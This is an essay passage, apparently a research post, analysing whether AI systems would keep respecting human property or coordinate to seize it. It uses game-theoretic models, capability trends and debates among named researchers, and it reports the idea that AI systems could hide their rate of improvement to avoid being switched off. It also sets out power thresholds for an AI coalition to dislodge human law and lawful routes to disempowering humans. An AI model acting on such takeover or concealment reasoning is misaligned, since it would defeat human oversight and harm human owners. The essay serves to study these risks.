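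The inherited order is the better choice while *p* is above 0.6, because *p* is then greater than 1.5 × (1 − *p*). A system that moves alone gets almost nothing, and the others have a reason to follow only when the movers hold more than 40 per cent of all power. If 1,000 systems have equal power, at least 401 have to move together. If each model family acts as one, three families with 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the power are enough, but the two largest, with 35 per cent between them, are not.

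The movers lose at first. With 45 per cent of power on the rival order, each of them gets 0.675, compared with 1 before the move. Those who stayed get 0.55, so they follow, and everyone ends up with 1.5. But the three families may not risk moving if they are unsure that the others will follow. A group gains immediately from moving only if it holds more than two-thirds of all power.

The rival's advantage might consist entirely of the human property that AI systems would share out among themselves. Since such a seizure multiplies their holdings by 1/(1 − *h*), a rival worth 1.5 corresponds to a human share *h* of one third. The same calculation for other shares gives these thresholds:

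| Human share of wealth | Value of the rival order | Power needed for the rest to follow | Power needed for movers to gain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 49% | 95% |
| 33% | 1.5 | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 10% |

As with the precedent effect, small holdings are safer than large ones. In the table, humans have wealth but almost no power. If they had half of both, the movers would still need a third of all power, but that would be two-thirds of the power held by AI systems. The most dangerous case is the one where AI systems gain power much faster than property.

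### Rare deviations and long waits

A group can switch conventions without anyone planning it. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modeled people who repeatedly play a coordination game with two conventions, usually choosing the best response to what others have recently done but sometimes experimenting or making mistakes. Occasionally, so many deviate at once that the other convention becomes the better choice, and the whole group moves to it. Either convention can be upset this way, but one usually takes more simultaneous mistakes to upset. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time at that convention, which Young called stochastically stable.

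In a game with two options, this is essentially the risk-dominant convention, the one a party would choose if it thought the others were equally likely to choose either. In the example above, the rival is risk-dominant because at even odds it is worth 0.75 and the inherited order 0.5. It takes more than 40 per cent of power to upset the inherited order and more than 60 per cent to upset the rival. Given enough time, random deviations should therefore replace the inherited order with the rival, which should then last.

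The time needed depends heavily on how many parties decide independently. Suppose they have equal power and each has a 1 in 100 chance every day of trying the order not in use.

| Independent parties | Average wait to leave the inherited order | Average wait to return to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 years | 690 years |
| 10 | 113,000 years | 2.3 billion years |
| 20 | 18 billion years | about 4 billion billion years |

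With four parties, two have to deviate on the same day to dislodge human law, and with 20 parties, nine do. Random mistakes would therefore never dislodge it among thousands of independent AI systems, but they might within a few years if there were only four independent parties. Deviations by AI systems might not be independent, though, because one faulty update could change every copy of a model at once.

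Researchers have known since the early 1990s that a convention can take a long time to be replaced. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites work by Glenn Ellison showing that the wait can be "incredibly long", and later work showing that it is shorter when a group can move through a series of nearby states. A legal order is easier to leave if parties can change one rule at a time than if they must abandon it all at once.

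Which order wins also depends on the assumption that the inherited order is worthless to a party that uses it alone. If human courts, banks and land registries went on serving anyone who used them, it would be worth something even to a lone user. Suppose it is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × *p*, where *p* is the share of power held by its users, so that it is still worth 1 when everyone uses it. The rival would then need nearly 53 per cent of power to take over, and the inherited order would be risk-dominant, even though the rival would still be worth 50 per cent more if everyone adopted it. Functioning human institutions could therefore protect human law even among AI systems that would all prefer a rival order.

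The other assumption is that parties are equally likely to deviate under either order. *Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts a 1996 proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that suitable differences in the rate of mistakes can make any stable convention the one that lasts. If each of the ten parties above deviated on 1 day in 100 under the inherited order but on 1 day in 10 under the rival, they would leave the rival after about 300 years on average and the inherited order after about 113,000 years. Training that made AI systems reluctant to break human law but not other codes might have this effect.

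### When a shift in power breaks a bargain

These models keep each party's power fixed, but AI systems are likely to become much more powerful over time. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the likely result and avoid the destruction. They may fail to agree because each side has private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate it. They may also fail because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once nobody can hold it to them, which Fearon called a commitment problem. Assadi uses the same theory to argue that AI systems would find it hard to coordinate perfectly against humans, but it applies equally to a bargain between AI systems and humans.

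Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gave a condition for when such a shift leads to a fight. Let *B* be the value of everything the two sides could divide, now and in future. Let *M* be the least that a side can guarantee itself, which it can do by fighting, and let δ be the weight that both sides give to next year's value compared with this year's. The declining side attacks if

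δ × *M*(rising side, next year) − *M*(rising side, now) > *B* − *M*(rising side, now) − *M*(declining side, now).

The left side of the inequality is how much the rising side's guarantee is about to grow, and the right side is what a fight would destroy. If the growth is larger than the loss, the rising side can make no offer that the declining side would prefer to fighting now.

Suppose humans and AI systems share a world that produces 10 a year, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The whole future is then worth 100. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything. Humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so by fighting they can secure an expected 60 and the AI systems an expected 20. The war would destroy the remaining 20.

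If the AI systems' chance of winning rises from 30 to 60 per cent by next year, they can then guarantee themselves 50, which is worth 45 today. Humans can therefore get at most 55 by keeping the peace but 60 by fighting, so humans attack. If the chance rises only to 45 per cent, the AI systems' guarantee next year is worth 31.5 today, and a deal can leave humans with up to 68.5. In this example, peace breaks down if the AI systems' chance of winning rises above about 54 per cent within a year.

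Here the humans strike first, because they can see that their position is about to get worse. They might switch off the AI systems they still control. AI systems that foresaw this would have a motive to hide how fast they were improving.

A slower shift avoids the war, but it doesn't save human wealth. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose by 5 points a year, from 30 to 80 per cent over ten years, Powell's condition for war would never be met. But the value humans could guarantee themselves would fall from 60 to 10, and fighting would never be better for them than accepting slightly worse terms. Powell's model, however, has only two sides. If older AI systems were also losing ground to newer ones, they would share humans' interest in holding the newer ones to the existing terms.

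### Renegotiating a constitution

The economist James Buchanan described a similar process inside a single society. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined people without law who produce goods, steal from one another and guard what they have. They eventually reach a state in which nobody gains by stealing or guarding more, and what each person holds depends on their strength. They could then all gain by agreeing to disarm, which would save them the effort of stealing and guarding. In Buchanan's account, this agreement creates property rights.

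After people bargain over rights, their relative strength changes while the rights stay the same. Those who have become stronger come to expect more from a new bargain. Buchanan thought that people were less likely to keep the old bargain the further their legal share fell below what they could expect from a new one.

The figures from the war example show how much change a constitution might survive. At first, humans can guarantee themselves 60 and the AI systems 20, so both sides prefer peace under any law that gives humans between 60 and 80. If the law gives humans 65, the AI systems accept the remaining 35 until their chance of winning a war passes 45 per cent, when they could get more by fighting. The range of acceptable laws is as wide as the total cost of a war, so a constitution lasts longer when its collapse would destroy more. If a war cost each side 20 instead of 10, the same law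 would last until the AI systems' chance of winning passed 55 per cent.

Buchanan wrote that if people differed enough in strength, the weak might agree to something like slavery, working for the strong in return for a little more than they needed to survive. If human work were no longer worth anything to AI systems, humans could not get even those terms by offering it.

### How sudden the shift would be

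Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if one AI system quickly became far more capable than everyone else. The usual reason to expect this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, become better at research and so improve it faster still. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the rate of research. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took a year, then under the model there would be an unlimited number of doublings within three and a half years, and progress would stop only at some limit that the model omits. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes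 twice as long as the last, and progress slows.

The evidence on *r* is poor. Assadi most trusts a study of the chess program Stockfish, because it used a continuous record of changes to the code. That study gave the lowest of the software estimates he considered. Research on soybean yields gives an *r* below 1, whereas estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thought it about 50 per cent likely that *r* had been above 1 for AI in recent years. But that progress relied on more chips and more data. In an explosion the stock of chips would be fixed, and AI systems would have to produce their own data, which they can do for chess but not for geography. He therefore put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

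Measurements from 2026 show fast growth, but not clearly an explosion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, or about sevenfold growth a year. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that length by then. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in September 2026 that its index, which combines many tests, had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. These measurements don't test Assadi's estimate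 directly, because developers were adding chips throughout.

AI systems are also doing more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) independently tested agents on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

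Timelines for advanced AI vary widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI outperforms nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical work. The institute says recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

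Assadi's 5 to 10 per cent is a reasonable guess about an explosion on fixed hardware, but it is too low for the chance that his argument fails. Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts in a year compared with the losses from a fight, whatever causes the shift, and sevenfold annual growth in what AI systems can do might be enough without any explosion. But the length of task a model can complete is only loosely related to its power to seize property, which also depends on whether AI systems control the power stations, factories and weapons. People would have to hand these over, or AI systems would have to build them.

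## Arguments that AI systems would agree on an order without humans

AI systems that need common rules about property could choose rules that leave humans out, just as drivers could settle on either side of the road. Assadi lists three such orders that AI systems might prefer to the inherited one: a single superintelligent system owns everything, only parties with superhuman skill at coordination own property, or only AI systems own property, simply because they are AI systems. In their interview, Filan suggested a fourth order, in which only parties that do useful work own property.

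| Who may own property | Who loses it at the switch | Who might fear losing it later |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | Everyone else | Nobody, as no other owner is left |
| Superhuman coordinators | Humans and less skilled AI systems | Systems that newer ones may outclass |
| Parties that do useful work | Humans and AI systems without work | Systems that may become obsolete |
| AI systems | All humans | No AI system, unless the boundary moves again |

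Assadi expects AI systems to spare human property because each will fear losing its own, so the last column matters most. Among the orders with several owners, members have the least to fear in the one that admits every AI system.

### One system in control

Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain a single dominant system, but he thinks the software intelligence explosion that would probably produce such a system is unlikely. He told Filan that any solution to that danger lies outside property law, and he liked the idea of punitive damages for companies that nearly set off an explosion. Filan also asked about one system pulling ahead slowly without rivals, and about 20 systems all improving very fast. Assadi thought both cases were worse than gradual progress among many systems and less bad than a single system improving very fast.

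In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether one system will win. They count any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies working towards one end would be one AI. They also describe two ways several systems could become one without an explosion. Rivals might avoid the losses from competing by jointly building a successor to represent their combined goals, or by fusing their minds. Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent doesn't cover either route. Once only one system was left, a seizure of human property would alarm no other owner, so the precedent effect would no longer protect anyone.

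Assadi doubts that fusing minds has any point. He told Filan that nobody uses the simplest method, averaging the weights of two models of the same size, for any purpose. Developers do average variants of one model to improve it, but those variants share an ancestor and have nearly the same aims. Combining rivals with different goals would be much harder, so building a successor together seems more plausible.

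### Inspecting minds and building a successor

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have ways of trusting one another that humans can't share. One system could inspect another's mind to find out whether it meant to steal. If existing minds proved too hard to read, systems could redesign themselves to be readable. Two systems could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them. A system that can read a partner's intentions doesn't need to judge the partner by how it treats humans, so the partner could rob human owners without losing other systems' trust.

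Assadi answers that the private information and commitment problems in Fearon's theory of war would hamper AI systems too. He writes that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and more like brains than like software whose behaviour a programmer can prove. A system that handed over its weights would therefore not be making a binding promise. Assadi isn't sure that sharing weights would give AI systems an advantage over humans, because scanners can examine human brains too. Filan thinks AI systems do have an advantage, because developers can log a model's training data and settings, and researchers can look at every one of its artificial neurons. Two AI systems could therefore tell more easily than two people whether they were alike.

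Simulation is another way to learn about a partner. Assadi said that before starting a business with somebody, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud. If a thousand independent trials showed none, he could be 95 per cent confident that the person would commit fraud in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such scenarios. At that rate, a system that makes a million deals could still commit fraud about 3,000 times. It might also behave well only because it recognised a test. Assadi thinks humans could take part too, through digital emulations or models that learn from human data. Filan expects simulation to be much cheaper with AI systems. Assadi replied that cost alone would be a poor reason to exclude people who own a lot of capital.

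A "treaty bot", in Assadi's term, is an agent that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Nobody has to read an existing mind, but one party could hide a flaw or a back door in the agent while it is being built. Suppose two equally strong systems divide a world worth 100 and each uses 5 to guard its half, leaving each with 45. A joint successor that served both equally would need no guards, so each would get 50. If one system thinks the other has rigged the successor with probability *c*, and that a rigged successor would leave it with nothing, its expected share is 50 × (1 − *c*). It should agree only if *c* is below 10 per cent. If each system used 20 on guarding, it should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. Systems that use more of their resources guarding against each other would therefore accept a less trustworthy successor.

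Assadi also notes that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design a treaty bot or inspect one properly. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that humans could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. This helps explain why humans and weaker AI systems might be left outside such a treaty, but it doesn't show that the strongest systems would fail to make one.

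Assadi's objections are strong against the claim that AI systems would act like a single agent, but a seizure would require much less coordination than that. In the switching example, three model families with 45 per cent of all power could start a move that the rest would follow. Private information would make it harder for them to divide the proceeds, because each family would claim a share based on its strength and might exaggerate that strength. They could avoid most of this dispute by dividing human property in proportion to what each already owned.

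### Ants and ice cream sellers

If some parties coordinate far better than others, they might shut the others out of their property system, as people do with animals. Assadi replies with Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if they understood instructions and wages. Assadi thinks people would even give mosquitoes fake blood to leave them alone. Humans can understand an offer from an AI system, so he sees no such barrier to trade between them. He adds that very unequal parties already share one property system. A man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his property.

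Filan thought AI systems might see humans much as humans see ants, finding them slow to talk to and unable to grasp whatever had replaced the joint-stock company. He also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already found every major means of coordination. Assadi replied that people could keep the rights they did understand, as the ice cream seller does. Assadi added that if several advances in coordination lay ahead, systems that had made one would have reason to fear those that made the next. Filan agreed that exactly one remaining advance seemed as unlikely as none. Assadi's second argument fails once no advances remain, and Assadi would then have to rely on the weaker systems' threat to strike.

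Police and courts, as well as Amazon's restraint, keep the ice cream seller safe, and voters much like him choose the people who run those institutions. In an AI economy, the systems that controlled the police would need some reason to answer a human's call, and Assadi has to show that they would have one. His example does show that a large gap in sophistication needn't push the weaker party out of a property system.

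Assadi also thinks that a line between good and bad coordinators would be hard to use if AI systems varied widely in skill, because no particular level would stand out as the place to draw it. The line between humans and AI systems doesn't have this problem.

### A boundary everyone can see

Grace, who saw law as a standing majority that plotters have to win over in secret, thought a clear boundary between strong and weak would help plotters both while recruiting and afterwards. If society divides cleanly in two, a member of the stronger side can expect the rest of that side to join an attack unasked. The plotters can then approach fewer parties, so fewer can report them, and each recruit has less reason to fear punishment.

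A clear boundary between the victims and everyone else would also limit the precedent effect. If no similar line divides the winners, the seizure may look like a special case. If humans hold 5 per cent of all wealth, an AI system will hold back only if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of later losing everything. It might put that chance at 10 per cent and refuse to join if the victims were a mixture of humans and older AI systems, but put it at 2 per cent and take part if they were all humans.

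Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that AI systems could take human property while respecting one another's, and that none would think less of the others for it. They compare this to a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, whom you wouldn't consider a thief. They add that human law protects animals only in ways that suit human values and tastes, such as through limited laws on pets and ecosystems.

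Whether a robbery makes the robber look dangerous depends on how many others would have done the same. Suppose 10 per cent of AI systems would rob anyone who couldn't resist, 30 per cent would rob only humans and 60 per cent would rob nobody. A system that sees another rob a human should then raise its estimate that the robber would rob anyone from 10 to 25 per cent. But if the other 90 per cent would all rob only humans, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because every system would rob humans. The hen comparison fits this last case because nearly everybody eats eggs, so it works only if nearly every AI system is already willing to rob humans, which Assadi disputes. Farmers have also never recognised hens as owners, whereas AI systems may have spent years buying from human owners and paying them rent.

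Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. They predict that the humans there would soon hold almost all the real power. The arrangement clearly wouldn't last, even though nobody could predict the day it would end or what government would follow.

Their prediction is reasonable because the mice own so much. In the switching example, a group with about a tenth of all power could gain immediately by robbing powerless owners who held 90 per cent of the wealth, but it would need 95 per cent of all power if those owners held only 5 per cent. The mice are therefore a better model of the first years of powerful AI, when humans would still own nearly everything, than of a later period. Assadi expects humans to end up with a small share of the world's property, so he could agree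 with Yudkowsky and Soares that the mice would lose most of the city. He disagrees with them about whether the mice would keep a small part of it.

Assadi doubts that the line between humans and AI systems would matter as much as Grace feared, because most ways of dividing the world, including most natural ones, never lead to war. He asks why conflict should divide AI systems from humans, when mixed groups could fight other mixed groups and, later on, AI systems could fight one another. He also says that today's models don't have a particularly alien culture, and that most leading ones have values closer to his own than the average person's are. He doesn't rule out AI nationalism, or even nationalism within one model family. But many of the other possible lines would divide the world into sides that could badly hurt each other, whereas a coalition of AI systems against humans would have the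 weakest possible opponent.

Grace thought humans would be safer among a vast range of different robots and mixtures of robot and human, with trade and friendship between them. She thought it would be terrible to design a clear division between humans and robots from the start, for instance by giving them different laws or separate legal systems. Present law makes this division, because humans can own property and AI systems can't. Assadi warns that AI systems without rights would have an obvious reason to unite, as slaves did in revolts that ended in massacres of free people. If AI systems were given rights, Grace's argument favors letting them use the same contract and company law as everyone else, because a special code would mark the division again.

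If humans and AI systems both owned shares in a company, the share register would show who owned each share, so AI systems could cancel the humans' shares and leave the others alone. Debts would complicate a seizure more than mixed ownership would. If an AI system had lent 60 against a human's land worth 100, a seizure that cancelled the loan would take 60 from the lender and only 40 from the human. The other systems could honour the loan to keep the lender's support, but they would then have only 40 to share.

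### Useful today, obsolete later

Filan's distinction between useful and useless parties would exclude humans even if AI systems had no hostility towards them. Assadi replied that useful systems will one day be obsolete too. He added that some AI systems might want to retire and enjoy their savings, but he didn't want his argument to depend on this. Filan pointed out that developers would prefer systems without that wish. Assadi also thought that a system that didn't fear for its own property might worry about the property of those it employed or traded with.

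The strength of this argument depends on how soon a system expects to become obsolete. Suppose a seizure raises every AI system's yearly income by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the human share of wealth, but also establishes that each system will lose everything once it is obsolete. Suppose too that a system values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, and that its chance of becoming obsolete is λ in every year. It does better to hold back when

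*h* < 0.95λ / (0.05 + 0.95λ).

| Average time until a system is obsolete | Largest human share that this fear protects |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% |
| 100 years | 16% |
| 1,000 years | 1.9% |
| Never | 0% |

Upgrades would weaken the protection. If a tenth of systems were due to become obsolete each year but engineers could upgrade nine out of ten of them, the average time before a system became obsolete would rise from 10 years to 100, and the protected human share would fall from 66 to 16 per cent. If progress stopped altogether, the best systems would no longer risk being surpassed. Assadi replies that changing fashions would still make some systems obsolete, but the argument would then depend on how fast fashions changed. On these figures, they would have to make one system in a hundred obsolete each year to protect a human share of 16 per cent.

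Humans would be most exposed if progress had stopped and every AI system had reached the limit, because they would be the only ones who hadn't. They might avoid this by becoming easier to upgrade. Filan counts a digital emulation of a person as human, and Assadi suggested that an emulation should be about as easy to modify as an AI system. He doesn't rely on this, however, and it wouldn't help people who chose to keep their biological brains.

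The calculation assumes that a system cares about its own income after it stops working. A system that wanted only to make paperclips might not mind losing its savings if they went to a successor with the same goal. A model family could also pass its property from one generation to the next and never regard itself as retired.

Assadi's answer also works only if AI systems see the seizure as an attack on the useless. Humans without work would be both useless and human, so seizing their property could set a precedent for seizing property from the useless or only from humans. The winners would have good reason to say it applied only to humans, since this would reassure older AI systems. If those systems believed them, fear of obsolescence would no longer give them a reason to defend human property. Assadi's argument is therefore a good reply to Filan's line but a poor reply to the line between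 humans and AI systems.

### Whether AI systems would need general rules

Each of these orders keeps some form of ownership but changes who may own things. More radically, AI systems might have little use for general rules. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a lecture given at Oxford in February 2024 by Vincent Chiao, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that agents without human limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. His university page lists a written version as a forthcoming chapter in *Artificial Intelligence, Humans, and the Law*, a collection that Routledge published on 31 October 2025.

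The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* explains that legal philosophers tend to describe the rule of law as rule by general norms that lawmakers set in advance and make public, not by orders to particular people. Chiao argued that the value of such rules depends on human limits. People can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. Advanced AI systems don't have the same limits, so the rule of law may become less valuable as other technologies take over its functions.

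A speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. It is useful because drivers and police can't work out the safest speed for every car at every moment. A system that could work this out and tell every car would have less need of a limit. Property law has a similar drawback, because an owner may leave a field idle while a neighbour could use it well. Hume accepted this as better than endless quarrels over who should have what. If AI systems could settle that question without a quarrel, they could give the field to a new user every day and do without titles. Humans would do badly under this arrangement, since they would seldom be the best users of anything.

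Better reasoning wouldn't be enough to end Hume's quarrel, however. Each AI system would still have a motive to exaggerate how well it could use the field, unless the others could inspect its mind. However clever it was, a system would also be unlikely to build a factory if the others could reassign the factory as soon as a better user appeared. General rules also save bargaining. Among 1,000 parties there are 499,500 pairs, and among a million there are nearly 500 billion. Very fast systems could handle many more bargains than people can, but a common rule would still take less work.

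Chiao wrote about the value of governing human conduct by law, so applying his argument to property among AI systems extends it. Others value law for more than its results. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that debates about replacing judges with AI have paid too little attention to reciprocity and to whether decision-makers can explain and answer for their decisions. People have good reason to want these things from any system that rules on their property, but AI systems that could check one another's reasoning directly might care less about them.

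Even if AI systems gave up general rules among themselves, those that still dealt with people would need rules simple enough for people to follow. They might keep human law for those dealings and use something else with one another, which would create the separate legal systems that Grace warned against.

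## How the order could change by lawful means

AI systems could honour every deed and contract and still leave humans with very little, because law includes rules for changing the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained these rules in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a community whose only rules told people what they must and must not do. Nobody could repeal a rule or make a new one, and a rule would disappear only as people gradually stopped objecting when others broke it. In an extreme case, nobody could even release a neighbour from a duty or transfer a benefit to somebody else.

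Hart's remedy was rules of change, which give certain people the power to make and abolish other rules. He thought a legislature's power to pass a statute closely resembled an owner's power to sell a house, because people use both to deliberately change who has which rights and duties. AI systems that bought and sold property would use such powers every day. Humans could also lose their land this way, if they sold it and spent the money.

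If AI systems settled on inherited law, they would also settle on its procedures for changing the law. In the switching example, AI systems with more than 40 per cent of all power had to move together to a rival order, and they lost at first. A statute avoids this because, once a legislature has passed it, everyone expects everyone else to apply it from the same day, so nobody has to move early. Its supporters can also campaign openly, whereas Grace's plotters had to win over a majority in secret. Path dependence could therefore keep a legislature in place for centuries without preserving any particular law it had passed.

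### Taxes on land and materials

Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist, proposed taxing land at close to the full rent it could bring in, whatever its owner did with it. Suppose a large flat has room for 300 server racks, and each rack would earn $1,000 a year there after the cost of machines, electricity and cooling. If a government taxed space at 80 per cent of what it could earn, the tax on the flat would be $240,000 a year. An AI system that filled the flat with racks would pay the tax and keep $60,000. A person who lived there would owe the same amount and would need $4.8 million invested at 5 per cent to pay it.

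The tax bill depends on how scarce space is. If the same racks could earn $900 a year each in a desert where land was free, nobody would pay more than $100 a year per rack to put them in the flat. The space would then be worth $30,000 a year, and the tax would be $24,000. The person could also move to the desert. Hanson's picture of ems crowded into a few cities is reassuring because it leaves most of the Earth cheap.

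AI systems might instead want nearly all land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these could then become too expensive for humans, even while the economy produced more of everything else. A tax on materials would have a similar effect, and in principle a government could apply it to the carbon in a human body.

A general land tax would alarm other owners much less than a seizure would, because it singles out no group and AI systems that made full use of their land could afford it. Assadi's precedent effect would still apply to some extent, since an obsolete AI system with idle land would owe as much as a human. But Assadi points out that property law was different in the Roman Republic than in Song China or modern America. His argument gives AI systems a reason to want secure property of some kind, and they could have that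 under a tax code that humans couldn't afford.

A tax on humans alone would be easier to recognise as a threat. Suppose humans held 5 per cent of all wealth, and a government took 3 per cent of their holdings every year and gave it to AI systems. If human wealth otherwise grew as fast as the economy, humans would hold only about 1.1 per cent of all wealth after 50 years. But the AI systems' share would rise only from 95 to about 98.9 per cent, a gain of about 4 per cent. An AI system would do better to oppose the tax if it thought the tax added more than about a 4 per cent chance of losing everything, which is close to the 5 per cent chance that would deter it from supporting an outright seizure of human wealth. Humans therefore have more to fear from taxes that apply to everybody.

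Constitutional limits on takings protect owners from some of this. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but American courts rarely treat an ordinary tax as a taking. A government could also tax property first and then take it. At a 5 per cent return, the flat would sell for about $6 million without the tax and about $1.2 million with it, so the government could pay the full market price after imposing the tax and still get the flat for a fifth of its earlier value.

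### Votes and offices

AI systems could own property without being able to vote. Corporations already own property and sue in court but cannot vote in national elections, and Salib and Goldstein took corporations as the model for the rights they propose. Under their proposal or Assadi's, the electorate could therefore remain entirely human.

If a country gave AI systems votes, much would depend on how it counted them. Suppose the country had 50 million human voters and its constitution could be changed by three-quarters of all votes. If every running copy of a model had a vote, 150 million copies could change the constitution even if every human voted against it. A population of one million copies that doubled each year would pass that number within eight years. If each model family had one vote instead, five families would have only five votes. Counting copies would also let anyone with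 enough money win an election by renting computers to run more of them.

The main reply to this danger is that humans would control constitutional amendment. Amending the United States Constitution takes the consent of three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block a change. As long as human voters ran at least 13 states, AI systems couldn't gain the vote by amendment without human agreement. But ordinary taxes don't need an amendment, and humans might agree to changes that harmed them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

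Established groups have lost power by lawful votes before. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a British budget that included new taxes on land. Most of its members had inherited their seats, and many owned large estates. After two elections, the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers, enough to outvote the existing ones. In 1911 the Lords gave way and passed an Act that ended their power to block such budgets, though the landowners kept their estates.

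A reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that present law gives AI systems no property rights. The reader suggested that anyone who expects AI systems to win such rights is assuming they will have the leverage to change the law. With that much leverage, they could presumably change other laws too. Assadi could answer that humans would choose to grant the rights early on, for their own safety, in which case the change would be little evidence of AI systems' power.

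### Shares and index funds

Humans who no longer worked might live on shares, which a company can dilute by issuing new ones. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares, worth $10 each. If it sells another 100 million at $10, it is worth $2 billion and each share is still worth $10, but the existing owners' voting power has halved. If it instead sells the new shares to AI systems at $2, it is worth $1.2 billion and each share is worth $6. The existing owners have lost 40 per cent of their money, although they still hold all their shares.

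Company law usually restricts such sales, for instance by requiring directors to act in the company's interest. But a legislature can relax those restrictions, and owners with most of the votes can often approve a sale that the others oppose. If AI systems held most of the shares, humans would depend on the courts to block such sales.

Index funds, the common reply, hold small stakes in hundreds of companies, so they grow with the companies' combined value and protect their owners against the failure or dilution of any one company. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discussed another blogger's argument that everybody will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which means that all existing capital will grow at the same rate. But an index fund doesn't help if a change in the law makes dilution easier everywhere,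 or if the fastest-growing companies never sell shares to the public. If humans owned half of all listed companies, and those companies came to hold only a tenth of the world's capital, those shares would give them 5 per cent of it.

Index funds could also help people with land taxes, because they could pay the tax out of the fund's growth. How long the money lasts depends on how fast the fund grows relative to the tax. Suppose someone's savings would cover 20 years of land tax at today's level. If the savings and the tax grow at the same rate, whether 20 or 50 per cent a year, the savings will run out after 20 years. If the savings grow by 20 per cent a year and the tax by only 10 per cent, the savings will never run out, and any starting amount above 12 years' worth of tax would be enough. Index funds would therefore protect people well if AI systems found plenty of cheap space and energy,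 and badly if the price of land rose as fast as the economy grew.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their institutions without AI systems seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. They think economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because both depend on human work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why governments have had to educate them and give them political rights. If AI systems did this work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

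Their main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue. Because such a state needs little tax from its citizens, they take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of its elites and its army. This is suggestive, but institutions that are already strong may survive, as in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to staff its police and courts, and even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. A state run by AI systems might not need people for any of these jobs.

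Patel compares humans with pensioners to answer the worry that a state will support only the people it needs. Supporting humans might cost AI systems a much smaller share of their income than the fifth that well-paid Americans give up. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size while the human population stayed the same, giving every person today's average income would take 1 per cent of output. But legislatures set pensions and could cut them once humans had lost political power. Even a generous pension wouldn't guarantee anybody a home if a land tax could exceed it.

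Voters might also notice what was happening and stop it. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would prevent politicians from winning elections by campaigning against mass poverty. This is a good objection to the harshest scenario, in which people starve while the economy booms. It is weaker if people live comfortably and only their share of wealth and influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They expect ordinary economic statistics to look excellent during such a decline. By the time living standards fell, AI systems might be running the police and able to prevent unrest before it started.

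The process could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they assume that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped while states still needed human officials and soldiers, citizens would keep much of their bargaining power.

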